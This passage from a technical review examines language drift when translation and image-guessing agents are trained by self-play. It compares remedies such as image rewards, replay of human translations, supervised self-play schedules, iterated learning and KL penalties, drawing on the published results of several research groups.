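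The recall figures also have limits. They come from the TED talks, where the agents learned their English, and not from the captions, so they measure whether ordinary usage survived outside the game. Lee and colleagues give no figure for the pretrained speaker, so we can't tell what share of the lost nouns came back. A synonym such as "kid" for "child" counts as a miss. The images also raised recall of "to" by 7 points, although a photo can hardly show whether a sentence needs that word, so part of their effect may have been to keep the speaker closer to its old English in general.

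Word frequencies followed the same pattern. The speaker trained on reward alone underused the most common English words, perhaps because they do little to distinguish one sentence from another. Adding the language model made the speaker overuse them. Its messages also often ended in stray quotation marks, which are frequent in many text corpora but rare in captions. The language model assigned slightly higher probability to this speaker's English than to that of the speaker trained with both anchors, although this speaker's English matched the human translations less well. The speaker with both anchors had word frequencies closest to those of the pretrained speaker.

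On the captions, the pretrained speaker used 2,867 different words. This fell to 2,438 with the language model and rose to 2,550 when images were added, which reversed about a quarter of the drop. The speaker trained on reward alone used the most different words, 3,197, but repeated itself within messages: only 65% of its words were new to the message they appeared in, compared with 91% in human captions. Its messages averaged about 14 words, roughly the average length of the French captions, so it was apparently writing up to the length cap.

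### Do the photos matter, or the captions?

The ranker learned what a child looks like from people's captions, so the image term brings in human language as well as photos. Any system that checks "child" against a picture has to learn the connection from people, so this isn't a defect in itself. But it raises the possibility that the images helped mainly by making the speaker sound more like a caption writer.

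The BLEU scores are consistent with this. Without images, the COCO language model preserved the English better (25.05) than the WikiText model did with them (23.65). Adding caption text to the WikiText model gave 23.60, practically the same as adding the ranker. Images also seem to help less when the language model has been trained on captions. They added 2.02 points to the WikiText model's score, but between 1.14 and 1.19 to the other three. With three runs each, these gains are too uncertain to establish that the benefit shrank.

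The fairest comparison is probably with the Flickr30k language model, because it and the ranker were trained on the same captions. The ranker was also trained to match each caption to its photo. The gain in that comparison was 1.14 points, the smallest of the set, with a standard deviation of 1.62 across the runs that used images. A more direct test, which Lee and colleagues don't report, would give the ranker the wrong photo for each message. If the English improved just as much, the photos would be contributing nothing.

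A further complication is that the game and the ranker share their photos. Multi30k extends Flickr30k, and the English sentence that the game sets aside for evaluation is one of the photo's five Flickr30k captions. Elliott and colleagues count 145,000 training captions in Flickr30k, or five for each of 29,000 photos, and the game's training set has the same number of photos. Lee and colleagues don't state which photos they used for the ranker. If they followed the standard split, the ranker had already been trained on every photo in the game's training set, together with the human English that the agents never receive.

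For those photos, the ranker may rely partly on memorized caption wording instead of the content of the picture. The reward would then push the speaker toward the hidden human sentence, making the image term somewhat like a supervised update. The test photos would still be new to the ranker under the standard split, so this wouldn't inflate the scores through simple copying. But it would mean that someone whose photos have no captions shouldn't expect the same benefit. The COCO captions come from a separate collection, so the strong result for that language model doesn't depend on the overlap.

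### What the ranker can't check

The ranker is also poor at recognizing how word order changes meaning. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested this ability with 400 pairs of photos whose captions contain the same words in a different order, such as a tree in a shopping cart and a shopping cart in a tree. A VSE++ model trained on Flickr30k chose the right caption for both photos in 20% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing and 89.5% for people.

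A better ranker of this general type would have helped only to a limited extent. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that the largest SigLIP 2 model tested chose both captions correctly in 38.75% of cases. When it also had to choose the right photo for each caption, it succeeded in 13.25%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

The training method helps explain the weakness. The wrong captions come from a random batch, and even the one hardest to rule out usually describes a very different scene. In one example from Faghri and colleagues, the photo shows a blond girl jumping over a puddle, and the hardest wrong caption describes a woman sitting on the ground among drawings. A ranker can choose the right caption by matching a few nouns and verbs to the photo, without representing who is doing what.

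An image reward of this kind could therefore detect that the speaker had used "punk" instead of "child", but miss a message in which a child and a dog had swapped places. It also does little to encourage correct word order. This may explain the weak result with images alone, where the speaker may have been naming the right things in the wrong order.

Lee and colleagues explain that result similarly, saying that a small improvement is to be expected because BLEU mainly measures surface form. This is reasonable, but it weakens their case for the combined system. If BLEU can't detect the meaning that images preserve on their own, a higher BLEU score with both anchors can't show that meaning was preserved either. Recall of nouns and verbs for the images-only speaker would have helped settle this, but the paper gives it only for the other three versions.

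### How certain is the gain from images?

To check that the improvement was real, the researchers compared results with and without images for each language model. From each set of three runs, they took the one with the median German score. They then paired the two speakers' English messages sentence by sentence and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences consistently favor one speaker. They repeated the test on resampled versions of the test set. The difference was significant at their threshold of 0.02 with every language model, and also without one.

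This shows that two particular trained speakers differ by more than the choice of test sentences would explain. It doesn't account for random variation between training runs, which matters here because the gain with the WikiText model was 2.02 points, while the standard deviations between runs were 1.25 and 1.91. None of the five gains is individually more than about two standard errors. But all five are positive, so images probably improve English BLEU by a point or two in this setup.

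Lu and colleagues repeated the reward-only runs with the Gumbel estimator instead of REINFORCE. They measured form by the average negative log-probability of the English under a caption language model, where higher is worse. They measured content with the test described earlier, in which an image ranker has to find the right photo among twenty from the English message alone. They later also tried replaying human translations in this game.

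| Training | English BLEU | Negative log-probability | Right photo found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Reward only, with length cap | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |

The length cap hardly improved fluency, but it recovered most of the lost photo retrieval score. In these runs, the capped messages were badly formed but still carried most of the content that the ranker could detect. Without the cap, the score may have been low partly because strings of repeated words and full stops disrupted the ranking, rather than because words had changed their meaning. Lee and colleagues capped every message, so a good part of their 14.80-point loss was probably structural drift too. The comparison is loose, because their capped speaker lost far more BLEU than this one did.

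Lu and colleagues also tried a caption language model as an extra reward, without images. It improved both the English and the German compared with reward alone, but the English still drifted. They then asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English messages. The judges preferred the pretrained speaker to the uncapped reward-only one 75% of the time when they could see the French source, and so could judge meaning, and 84% of the time when they saw only the English. With 315 and 638 judgments spread over ten pairings, the gap is too small to separate the loss of meaning from the loss of grammar.

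## When to imitate and when to self-play in an image-guessing game

Lee and colleagues kept their speaker using English with extra reward terms. A more direct way is to give the agents human examples of the game itself and keep returning to them during self-play, as the negotiation agents did after every four reward updates. Lowe and colleagues, at the research institute MILA and Facebook, systematically compared forms of supervised self-play to see whether the human examples should come before, during or after self-play. Because human examples are expensive, the researchers mainly wanted to get the most out of a fixed number of them.

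### A language that fits the data and solves the task

They treat a language as a set of allowed messages plus a mapping that scores how well each message fits each observation:

$$L : O \times A_L \to [0,1]$$

Here *O* is the set of things an agent can observe and *A*_L is the set of messages. In an image game, English is the mapping between photos and the descriptions people give of them. The target language, *L*\*, is known to agree with the human examples and to let agents who use it earn a high reward. Training searches for a language that meets both constraints.

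In the button game, one human example of "red" for a triangle rules out the swapped code. With a larger vocabulary, the examples may not cover every word, and many languages can then satisfy both constraints.

### Rebuilding an object and picking a photo

In the object game, the speaker sees an object with six properties, such as shape and colour. Each property has ten possible values, so there are a million possible objects. The speaker sends six words from a vocabulary of 60, and the listener has to rebuild the object from them. A program creates the artificial target language by giving each value its own word, so a blue shaded triangle is "blue, triangle, shaded". The researchers count how many examples the listener needs to reach 95% accuracy on new objects.

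In the image game, the speaker sees a photo and describes it in up to 15 English words, and the listener has to pick that photo out of ten. The human examples are captions from MS COCO and Flickr30k. The vocabulary has only 100 words, and the researchers drop any caption with more than 30% of its words outside it. The nine wrong photos are random, so the single word "dog" will often be enough to identify the right one. An agent could therefore score well even after its language has lost much of its detail.

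Both agents normally learn during self-play, and the speaker learns through the Gumbel-softmax estimator.

### Where random mixing came from

One of the schedules that Lowe and colleagues tested comes from *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016). In that paper's game, the speaker sees two photos, knows which one is the target and sends a single symbol. The agents started with no language and learned only from the game, reaching almost perfect success with a private code.

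To make the code readable, the researchers had the speaker switch at random, with equal probability, between playing the game and labelling photos with 100 ordinary object names. The two tasks shared part of the network, and each symbol in the game corresponded to one of the names. The agents still played perfectly, and the speaker used 88 of its 100 symbols, compared with 38 for a similar speaker that did no labelling. The researchers also grouped objects by the symbol the speaker used for them and compared the groups with 20 broad categories, such as weapons and mammals. Agreement rose from 41% to 70%.

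When the target had one of the 100 names, the speaker chose exactly that name in 47% of cases, against 1% by chance. The listener found the right photo almost every time, so in about half of these cases the agents succeeded with a symbol whose human label was not the target's name. Some of those labels may have been close in meaning, but a good part of the code remained private to the agents even though half of the updates were labelling practice.

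Lazaridou and colleagues then tested the speaker's words on people, using photos that mostly showed things outside the 100 names. People picked the right photo from each pair 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The speaker produced "dolphin" for a photo of the sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose correctly. People can evidently identify a picture from a word that is only loosely related to it.

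### Six schedules

Lowe and colleagues compared this kind of mixing with five other ways to combine the updates.

| Schedule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Self-play first | The agents invent a code that solves the task, then get supervised updates |
| Imitation first | The agents learn from human examples until they stop improving, then only self-play |
| Random mixing | A random draw picks the type of each update, supervised with probability 0.75 |
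| Alternating blocks | After initial imitation, blocks of self-play and supervised updates take turns |
| Alternating, speaker frozen | The same, but the speaker stops changing after the initial imitation |
| Alternating, speaker frozen at random | The same, but a coin flip decides whether the speaker can change |

The example command in Lowe and colleagues' code sets training to alternate 50 self-play updates with 50 supervised updates for each agent, a much larger share of human data than the negotiation agents received. The researchers added random freezing because agents with a permanently frozen speaker did poorly in self-play.

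### Why self-play first wastes the human examples

The researchers first varied how many of the human examples the agents received before the final stage of supervised training. In both games, using all of them at the start worked best. In the object game, self-play improved on plain imitation only when at least 17 examples came before it. In the image game, with 10,000 examples in total, accuracy on new photos was highest when every example came first. This result counts against having agents invent a language from scratch and later learn to translate it into a human one, an approach many researchers had hoped would work.

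One problem is that untrained agents struggle to find any code. While the speaker's messages are random, the listener does best to ignore them, and while the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by making them meaningful. But Lowe and colleagues show that even a good invented code is a bad place to start, using a smaller version of the object game with one property, ten values and ten words.

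Suppose the values are colours and the human examples cover only "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow". If imitation comes first, those four words have their human meanings when self-play begins. A speaker that sees purple can't score by saying "red", because the listener would answer with red. The agents do better by using a new word for purple. They end up with one word for each colour, and the original four words keep their human meanings.

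If self-play comes first, it also produces one word per colour, but the pairing is arbitrary. For example, "red" might mean purple and "pink" might mean red. The supervised updates then teach the agents that "red" means red, but "pink" also still means red because no human example contains it. Purple now has no word, so the agents fit the human examples perfectly but can no longer solve the task. If the original pairing was random and the updates change only the four covered words, each of the other six colours has a 4/10 chance of losing its word, so an average of 6 × 4/10 = 2.4 of the ten colours lose theirs.

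Imitating first avoids the collision, but it guarantees only a code that works. The six uncovered words can be matched to the six remaining colours in 6! = 720 ways. All 720 codes agree with the human examples and earn full reward, but only one is English. If self-play settled on one at random, on average one of the six words would get its human meaning. If the examples covered nine of the ten words, only one colour would be left for the last word. Self-play can therefore complete a human vocabulary only where the examples have already almost determined it. The image game is more favourable, because a network that has learned "dog" from some photos will usually apply it to other dogs.

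Lowe and colleagues also tested whether better invented languages would make it worthwhile to start with self-play. They used a program to generate 50 languages with the same structure as the target language but with the words and word order shuffled. They then distilled one agent from these languages, which means training a single network to reproduce the predictions of many, and fine-tuned it on examples of the target language. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't exploit the shared structure, and the agent needed three times as many examples to reach 95% as one distilled from 50 agents that had learned from human-style examples first.

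### The zigzag

All of this favours starting with imitation, but in the image game, imitation followed only by self-play did much worse than the schedules that kept going back to the captions. Training for too long can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers tested each schedule using the version of the model that had done best on held-out human data.

Freezing the speaker improved the results slightly and made training converge faster. Lowe and colleagues suggest that freezing reduces the drift in each round of self-play. The other differences between schedules were small, and the researchers doubt that the schedules would rank the same way in another domain.

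They also plotted how well the agents did with each other against how well they did in the target language as training alternated between self-play and supervision. Each block of self-play usually lowered the target-language score, and the next supervised block more than made up the loss, so the plot zigzags upward. The agents that got imitation first and then only self-play had no later supervised blocks to restore their score. With the alternating schedule, an agent taken out of training just after a self-play block would be at a low point. The repair also has limits, since a similar method broke down late in training in the translation game.

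The researchers describe self-play as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Many different networks can fit 10,000 captions, and some rely on chance patterns in those captions. Self-play discourages solutions that don't work in the game, and the supervised block moves the agents back toward English. This explanation is plausible, but self-play also gives the listener practice on messages that aren't in the human data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

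Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for the downward half of the zigzag in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*. If a language model already matches its supervised examples exactly, its imitation loss is as low as it can be, so any real change to the model during reward training raises it. They also show that supervised updates after reward training can lower the reward, and they found both effects in a small Qwen model. The theorem doesn't cover the upward trend in the image game, where the agents were still far from perfect on new captions.

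Recent work on mathematical reasoning supports starting with imitation but seems to disagree about whether to alternate it with reward training. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained a model to imitate worked solutions and rewarded it for correct answers. It averaged 52.5% on five benchmarks when imitation came first and 37.4% in the reverse order, but they recommended doing both at once. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs and badly chosen settings had weakened the imitation stage in several such comparisons. After they fixed these, imitation followed by reward training alone averaged 57.0 on their maths benchmarks, while the best mixed method, Fu and colleagues' own, averaged 53.2.

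The same schedule did very badly in the image game. But a maths benchmark scores only the final answer, so it wouldn't show whether words had lost their ordinary meanings. The image game tests the listener on human captions, which it understands less well after self-play without further supervision.

### Fifty agents and one student

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point may produce different languages. Lowe and colleagues used this variety by training 50 agents with supervised self-play from different starting points and distilling them into one student.

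In the image game, a single agent trained with alternating blocks beat one trained only on captions, with either 1,000 or 10,000 captions. The student did significantly better than the single agent. A majority vote among all 50 agents did better still, but it requires running every agent.

The colour example suggests why this might help. Fifty agents would agree on the four words that the human examples cover and fill in the other six in different ways. A student trained to match all of them gets consistent targets for the covered words and conflicting ones for the rest, so it is less likely to adopt any one agent's private convention. The researchers didn't check individual words to see whether this happened.

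However, agreement among agents in a population isn't evidence that they use words with their human meanings. A student whose teachers had started with 1,000 captions and one whose teachers had started with 10,000 both did well with unfamiliar agents from their own population, but the second did significantly better when an expert English speaker wrote the messages.

A population can also teach an agent to pick up new languages quickly. In an earlier workshop paper, *Seeded self-play for language learning*, Gupta, Lowe and colleagues trained a listener to adapt to one speaker after another in a version of the object game. The listener needed about 20 examples of a new language after practising with self-play agents, 60 after practising with hand-coded ones, and 150 with no such practice.

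### Listening well and speaking well

Lowe and colleagues report target-language scores only for trained listeners, which respond to messages from an expert speaker. They note that their approach could also train a speaker, but leave that to future work. Their results therefore show whether the word "dog" still leads the listener to the photo of a dog, but give little evidence of whether the trained speaker still writes "dog" when it sees one. If a listener learned both the human word and its partner's private substitute, it could pass the test while the speaker drifted.

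In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) study agents that have one component for speaking and another for listening, and that practise by talking to themselves. Without any examples of a target language, the agents learned different word meanings for speaking and listening, even though they could do the task in both roles.

In a further experiment, a programmed expert taught some agents only to listen, and they had to learn to speak the same vocabulary through self-play. This worked almost perfectly for objects with three properties. In a harder game, which described real things such as pelicans and forks by 597 attributes, the agents picked the right item 87% of the time as listeners. As speakers, they got the expert to pick the right item only 43% to 49% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Lowe and colleagues' speakers learned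 directly from human captions, so their gap between listening and speaking was probably smaller, but a listening score alone isn't enough to tell how much smaller.

Lovering and Pavlick also did well without a special schedule, which fits the small differences between most schedules in the image game. Human-style examples mattered far more than the schedule. When these examples were scarce, no amount of self-play produced a competent agent unless the agent also imitated the expert's messages.

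Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, later tested the speaker's own words in a similar image game with 5,000 human captions. By two measures, supervised self-play, which includes regular supervised blocks, produced slightly better English than imitation alone. BLEU rose from 24.2 to 26.1, and a learned score that compares the message with both the photo and a human caption rose from 5.2 to 5.5.

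The researchers' own method did better, at 29.3 and 6.6. It keeps adding agents to the population during training, because agents in a fixed population gradually converge on the same conventions. A variant that replaced the supervised blocks with a KL penalty did almost as well at the game, though its English may have differed.

Neither language score would detect a few swapped words. The comparison also doesn't include a speaker that continued with self-play alone after imitation, so it can't show how much drift the supervised blocks prevented.

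Gupta and colleagues therefore had people act as listeners in 1,000 games. Nobody played with the same agent twice in a row, so people couldn't learn, in the researchers' example, that a speaker always called cats onions. People understood the speaker from the growing population significantly better than the one from ordinary supervised self-play. Some of the remaining errors are hard to classify. For a photo of a bear walking into a road, the speaker from the growing population wrote "A black dog crossing the road with cars". The researchers attribute this to its vision, but judging from the message alone, a word could just as well have changed its meaning.

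## Replaying human translations during self-play, and why it can fail late

In the image-guessing game, returning to human captions repaired most of the damage that self-play did to the agents' English. Lu and colleagues tried a similar remedy in the French–English–German translation game and trained for much longer, and the English held steady for most of the run before it collapsed.

Their form of what Lowe and colleagues call supervised self-play doesn't alternate between the two kinds of update. Each step combines them in one loss:

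$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{replay}}$$

The task loss is the cross-entropy of the human German sentence, given the speaker's English message. The replay loss, weighted by α, is the cross-entropy on the human translations from the agents' pretraining. The speaker replays French-to-English translations and the listener replays English-to-German ones, to keep both agents close to human usage.

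The replayed sentences come from TED talks, while the game uses photo captions. Since each English sentence is paired with a French one, replay protects meaning as well as fluency. A speaker that began to translate the French word for "child" as "punk" would do worse on every sentence about a child in the talks. Replay presumably protects words like "harness" or "barbecue" less, since they seldom come up in talks.

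### Passing the listener's error back through a word

REINFORCE gives a whole message a single score, and its estimates vary a lot from one sampled message to the next. Lu and colleagues therefore used the Gumbel straight-through estimator, which estimates how each word affected the German translation.

The difficulty is that a choice between words is all or nothing. A tiny change in the speaker's parameters usually leaves the chosen word as it was, so ordinary calculus gives no direction for improvement. The estimator gets around this by adding random noise *g* to the log-probability of every word *v* in the vocabulary and turning the results into a smooth mixture:

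$$y_v = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\log p_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}$$

The speaker sends the word with the largest *y*. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each word is chosen with exactly its probability *p*. The temperature τ controls how evenly the mixture spreads over the words.

Suppose the speaker gives "red" probability 0.7 and "blue" 0.3, and the noise is 0.2 for "red" and 1.5 for "blue". Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.16 for "red" and 0.30 for "blue", so the speaker sends "blue". At a temperature of 0.5, the mixture is 71% "blue" and 29% "red". The listener receives only "blue", but the update treats the message as if it had been the mixture. If a little more "red" would have lowered the German loss, the update makes "red" more likely.

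This is an approximation because the listener never sees the mixture. Jang, Gu and Poole introduced the estimator in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) and compared it to an earlier estimator known to be biased. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains that a lower temperature reduces the bias but makes the estimates noisier.

### What replay preserved

In their earlier paper, Lu and colleagues report that without an anchor, German BLEU rose by 11.32 points and English BLEU fell by 10.2. In their summary table, which takes each run at its best German score, the English loss is 14.9 points. Another version, also trained on the task alone but with a cap on message length, lost only 6.0 points. The table below adds the replay results, averaged over five runs.

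| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-probability | Right photo found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Speaker frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task loss only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Replay, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Replay, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Replay, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |

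With α at 1, replay prevented all of the loss in English BLEU without lowering German BLEU. The weaker setting prevented about a third of the loss, and the stronger one lowered German BLEU by 2.5 points. The photo test is the best evidence here on meaning. At the two higher settings, the speaker did slightly better on it than before self-play, so replay evidently preserved more than grammar, though the ranker could miss changes in rarer words.

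Twenty-two human judges compared pairs of English messages, one from the replay agent and one from the pretrained agent. They preferred the replay agent 60% of the time when they could see the French source, but the pretrained agent 69% of the time when they saw only the English. Lu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained agent writes good sentences that translate the captions less well. The results fit that explanation, but the 60% comes from roughly 30 judgments and could easily be chance.

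The sample sentences do show some damage to individual words. Where the human caption has a man cooking burgers, the replay agent has a man "doing the kind on a black barbecue". "Kind" also appears in its versions of captions about rock climbing, hang gliding and a boy crawling on the floor. It seems to have become a filler for rare words, and the pretrained agent didn't use it in any of these captions. Because "kind" has so many uses, it carries little information, so this isn't a one-for-one swap like "punk" for "child", but a person reading the message still wouldn't learn that the man is cooking burgers.

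Other strange words predate self-play. The replay agent writes "the health" for a group of skiers, but so does the pretrained agent. Self-play also corrected some errors. The pretrained agent described a group of men as wearing black uniforms, while the replay agent correctly described the uniforms as blue. Some remaining errors are grammatical, such as "officers scottish" and "jacket green", which follow French word order. The German listener can presumably process that order, so the task does little to correct it.

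Lu and colleagues tracked individual words more closely in a smaller version of the object-rebuilding game, with five properties instead of six. The agents saw the correct words for only 10 of the 3,125 possible objects, then practised on 30 others. They started with about 65% accuracy at both using the right words and rebuilding the objects. As the language drifted, word 21 gradually replaced word 22, which names a different value of the same property, much as "red" might replace "blue".

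In that game, replay improved both scores, but the agents ended up better at rebuilding objects than at using the right words, so they rebuilt some objects correctly from the wrong words. The language score also became unstable towards the end of training. Lu and colleagues suspect that the agents had overfitted to the 10 replayed objects.

### The collapse after 150,000 steps

The table gives each run's scores at the point where its German was best, so it doesn't show how long the English stayed intact. In the follow-up paper, Lu and colleagues plot whole training runs, again with five random starting points. Replay raised the German score and kept English BLEU high at first, but the English score dropped suddenly beyond 150,000 steps. They describe the collapse as reproducible, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain it.

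One possible remedy is to give the human translations more weight by raising α. In the text, Lu and colleagues write that a larger α only delays the collapse, but their caption to the same curves allows that it might remove the collapse. Their training times are for 200,000 steps. If the curves stop there, they cannot show whether a larger α prevented the collapse or delayed it past the end. Either way, a larger α lowers the task score, German BLEU.

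Part of the problem may be what replay measures. Lu and colleagues show how it relates to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has two directions. If *Q* is the distribution of human text and *P* is the speaker's, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = E_Q[\log Q - \log P]$$

The speaker can't change *Q*, so it can reduce KL(*Q*‖*P*) only by giving human sentences a higher probability, which replay trains it to do. The KL penalty uses the opposite direction, KL(*P*‖*Q*), which averages over sentences that the speaker writes. The replay loss doesn't include the messages that the speaker sends in the game, so a speaker could keep translating lectures well while its captions got worse, if the network kept the two tasks separate.

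Lu and colleagues also tried the opposite direction in their earlier paper, using a language model trained on photo captions as *Q*. Both the English and the German were worse than with no anchor. They blame the part of the penalty that rewards varied output, since the language-model reward worked better without it.

### Do the two losses pull against each other?

To look for the cause, Lu and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses for the speaker. A gradient lists how the loss changes with each parameter, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. The cosine between the task gradient *g*_T and the replay gradient *g*_R is

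$$\cos = \frac{g_T\cdot g_R}{\|g_T\|\,\|g_R\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when both losses produce the same change, 0 when the two changes are unrelated, and −1 when they are exactly opposite. Early in training with α at 0.5, the cosine fluctuated around zero. It began to trend negative when English BLEU collapsed. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern with α at 0.7.

They propose that the mismatch between TED talks and captions causes the drift. Word frequencies differ between the two kinds of text, so the losses may be lowest for different speakers, and this conflict could make training unstable. They add that how conflicting gradients would trigger the drift is unclear.

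How much harm a negative cosine does depends on the size of the gradients as well. For a small step of plain gradient descent with step size η, the replay loss changes by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_T\|\,\|g_R\|\cos + \alpha\,\|g_R\|^2\big)$$

If the task and replay gradients are equally long and α is 0.5, the replay loss falls as long as the cosine between them is above −0.5. At a cosine of −0.2, the task gradient undoes only part of the benefit of replay. If the task gradient is five times as long as the replay gradient, the same cosine makes the replay loss rise. Lu and colleagues report the cosine but not the lengths, so their measurement doesn't show whether the replay loss was rising or falling.

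It is also uncertain whether the conflict between the gradients causes the collapse, because a collapse would also produce conflict. Once the speaker and listener rely on an unusual use of a word, the task loss favours keeping it and the replay loss favours the human word, so the gradients oppose each other because the language has already drifted. If the curves for conflict and collapse turn at the same time, their timing doesn't show which came first.

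The mismatch can't explain the timing by itself either, since the talks differed from the captions from the first step. The agents may improve at first without changing their lecture English, and after 150,000 steps the remaining gains in German may come mostly from changing the English. Nobody has tested this in the translation game.

Opposed gradients are common when training current language models. *CORD* (2026) combines reward training with imitation of a teacher model. The cosine between the two gradients was negative in 48.2% of 2,741 batches from an online shopping task. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) finds that the share of conflicts between supervised and reward training stays close to one half throughout joint training. Unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about half of the time by chance, so these figures resemble the early phase of the translation game. The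 late phase differs in that the cosine drifts steadily in one direction.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that the two kinds of training have no intrinsic conflict because both follow from one objective, which is to succeed at the task while staying close to a set of demonstrations. This doesn't count against Lu and colleagues' measurement, because the parts of a single objective can still conflict at a given moment. Their own loss, like any weighted sum, is a single objective in this sense.

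Experiments that change one thing at a time could help identify the cause of the collapse. *CORD* projects out the part of one gradient that opposes the other. If the same operation prevented the collapse in the translation game, gradient conflict would be a likely cause. To test the mismatch, researchers could replay translated captions instead of talks and keep everything else the same. Lu and colleagues report neither experiment.

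### Learning from a copy

Lu and colleagues' own alternative, seeded iterated learning, uses no human text after pretraining. The program copies the current speaker, called the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the task with a listener for a few thousand steps and then translates a set of French sentences. The student learns to imitate those translations, its listener adapts to it, and the program copies the student again to make the next teacher. In the follow-up paper, the best settings were 3,000 steps of task training, 200 steps of imitation and 300 steps for the listener.

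The idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the one before. The student has only a short time to learn, so it should pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's language and miss the irregular ones. In most rounds, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the imitation rounds after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with task training alone, English BLEU began to fall sharply each time.

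This filter should work better on broken sentences than on changed meanings. The student may not pick up "punk" for "child" if the teacher writes it only occasionally, but can easily learn it if the teacher writes it every time. The scores in the earlier paper fit this concern. The method reached 28.29 German BLEU and 29.40 English BLEU, and its English became more fluent than the pretrained speaker's. But its photo retrieval score was 21.7%, about the same as before self-play and 2 points below replay with α at 1. Its sample sentences also contain a filler, the non-word "datad", in many of the places where the replay agent writes "kind".

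The combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning, applies replay to the teacher only. The teacher minimises the task loss plus α times the replay loss, and the student still only imitates the teacher. This keeps human text in training without making the student optimise two losses at once.

| Training | English BLEU | Probability given to human translations |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | High, then collapses after about 150,000 steps | Highest |
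| Seeded iterated learning | Stays high | Much lower than with replay |
| Combined method | Stays high and ends highest | Between the other two |

All three reached similar German scores. In the combined method, the gradients showed no trend towards conflict and the English didn't collapse. Lu and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but the support is weaker than it looks. The method also replaces the speaker's language with a filtered copy every few thousand steps. That could prevent the drift directly, and without drift the two losses would conflict less.

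A high value in the last column doesn't guarantee good messages. In the test, the speaker predicts each word from the correct human words before it, whereas in the game it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. This may explain how replay could score best on human sentences and still fail to keep the speaker's messages in good English.

Lu and colleagues also tried adding human translations to the set the student imitates. The results were unstable and depended heavily on the proportion of human text. Even the best mixture did not beat the combined method. They suggest that learning from two kinds of English at once disrupts the filter.

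### Later tests in the same game

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues rebuilt the game in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (2022) and concluded that earlier work had overstated the drift. They used REINFORCE and trained every method for 40,000 steps, with five runs each. They also calculated BLEU differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
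|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 32.6 | 18.0 |
| Speaker frozen | 32.6 | 25.1 |
| Task reward only | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| Language-model reward | 31.5 | 30.2 |
| Replay | 32.9 | 28.5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 27.7 | 24.3 |
| KL penalty to a moving average | 32.6 | 29.8 |

Training on the task alone lowered English BLEU by only 2.6 points, compared with more than 14 in the two earlier studies. Replay again fully preserved the English, but it lowered German BLEU by 1.8 points. Seeded iterated learning did worse on both scores than training with no anchor. The researchers worked with the method's inventors for many months but could not reproduce its central finding, that a student can outperform the teacher it imitates. The method's advantage over replay is therefore in doubt.

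Their own method adds a KL penalty whose reference is a moving average of the speaker's parameters over training, rather than the frozen pretrained model. The penalty therefore discourages sudden changes more than distance from human English. In principle the average can drift too, but more slowly. Over 40,000 steps the English score didn't fall, and the German score was 1.3 points higher than with replay.

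Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to the length of training. They argue that the extra steps in the earlier experiments added only drift, because the German score levelled off while the English kept getting worse. They chose learning rates so that the sum of the two BLEU scores peaked at around 40,000 steps. Stopping early is sensible if someone can tell when to stop. The translation game has human English to compare with, but a dialogue agent that talks freely with its partner usually has no such reference. A run that ends at 40,000 steps also gives little evidence about a collapse that Lu and colleagues saw only after 150,000, though the step counts aren't exactly comparable because the training settings differed.

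Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested the trained listeners on human English instead of the speaker's messages. Almost none had become worse at understanding it, and the listener trained on task reward alone did as well as the one from the KL method. A listener can apparently learn its partner's altered English without forgetting human English. This supports the concern that good listener scores in the image-guessing game could have hidden drift in the speakers.

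Elastic Reset, a technique from 2023, uses the moving average as a reset point instead of a reference. At regular intervals, the program replaces the speaker with its own moving average, then resets the average to the pretrained model. Lu and colleagues had found that resetting the student to the pretrained model soon stopped the task score from improving. Resetting to the average keeps some of the recent progress, and the model recovers quickly. The technique gave the best results so far on a small translation benchmark of this kind, with higher reward and less drift for the same number of steps. It also beat the other methods tested on a film-review task and improved a technical question-answering chatbot built on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

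## Image descriptions tested on human listeners

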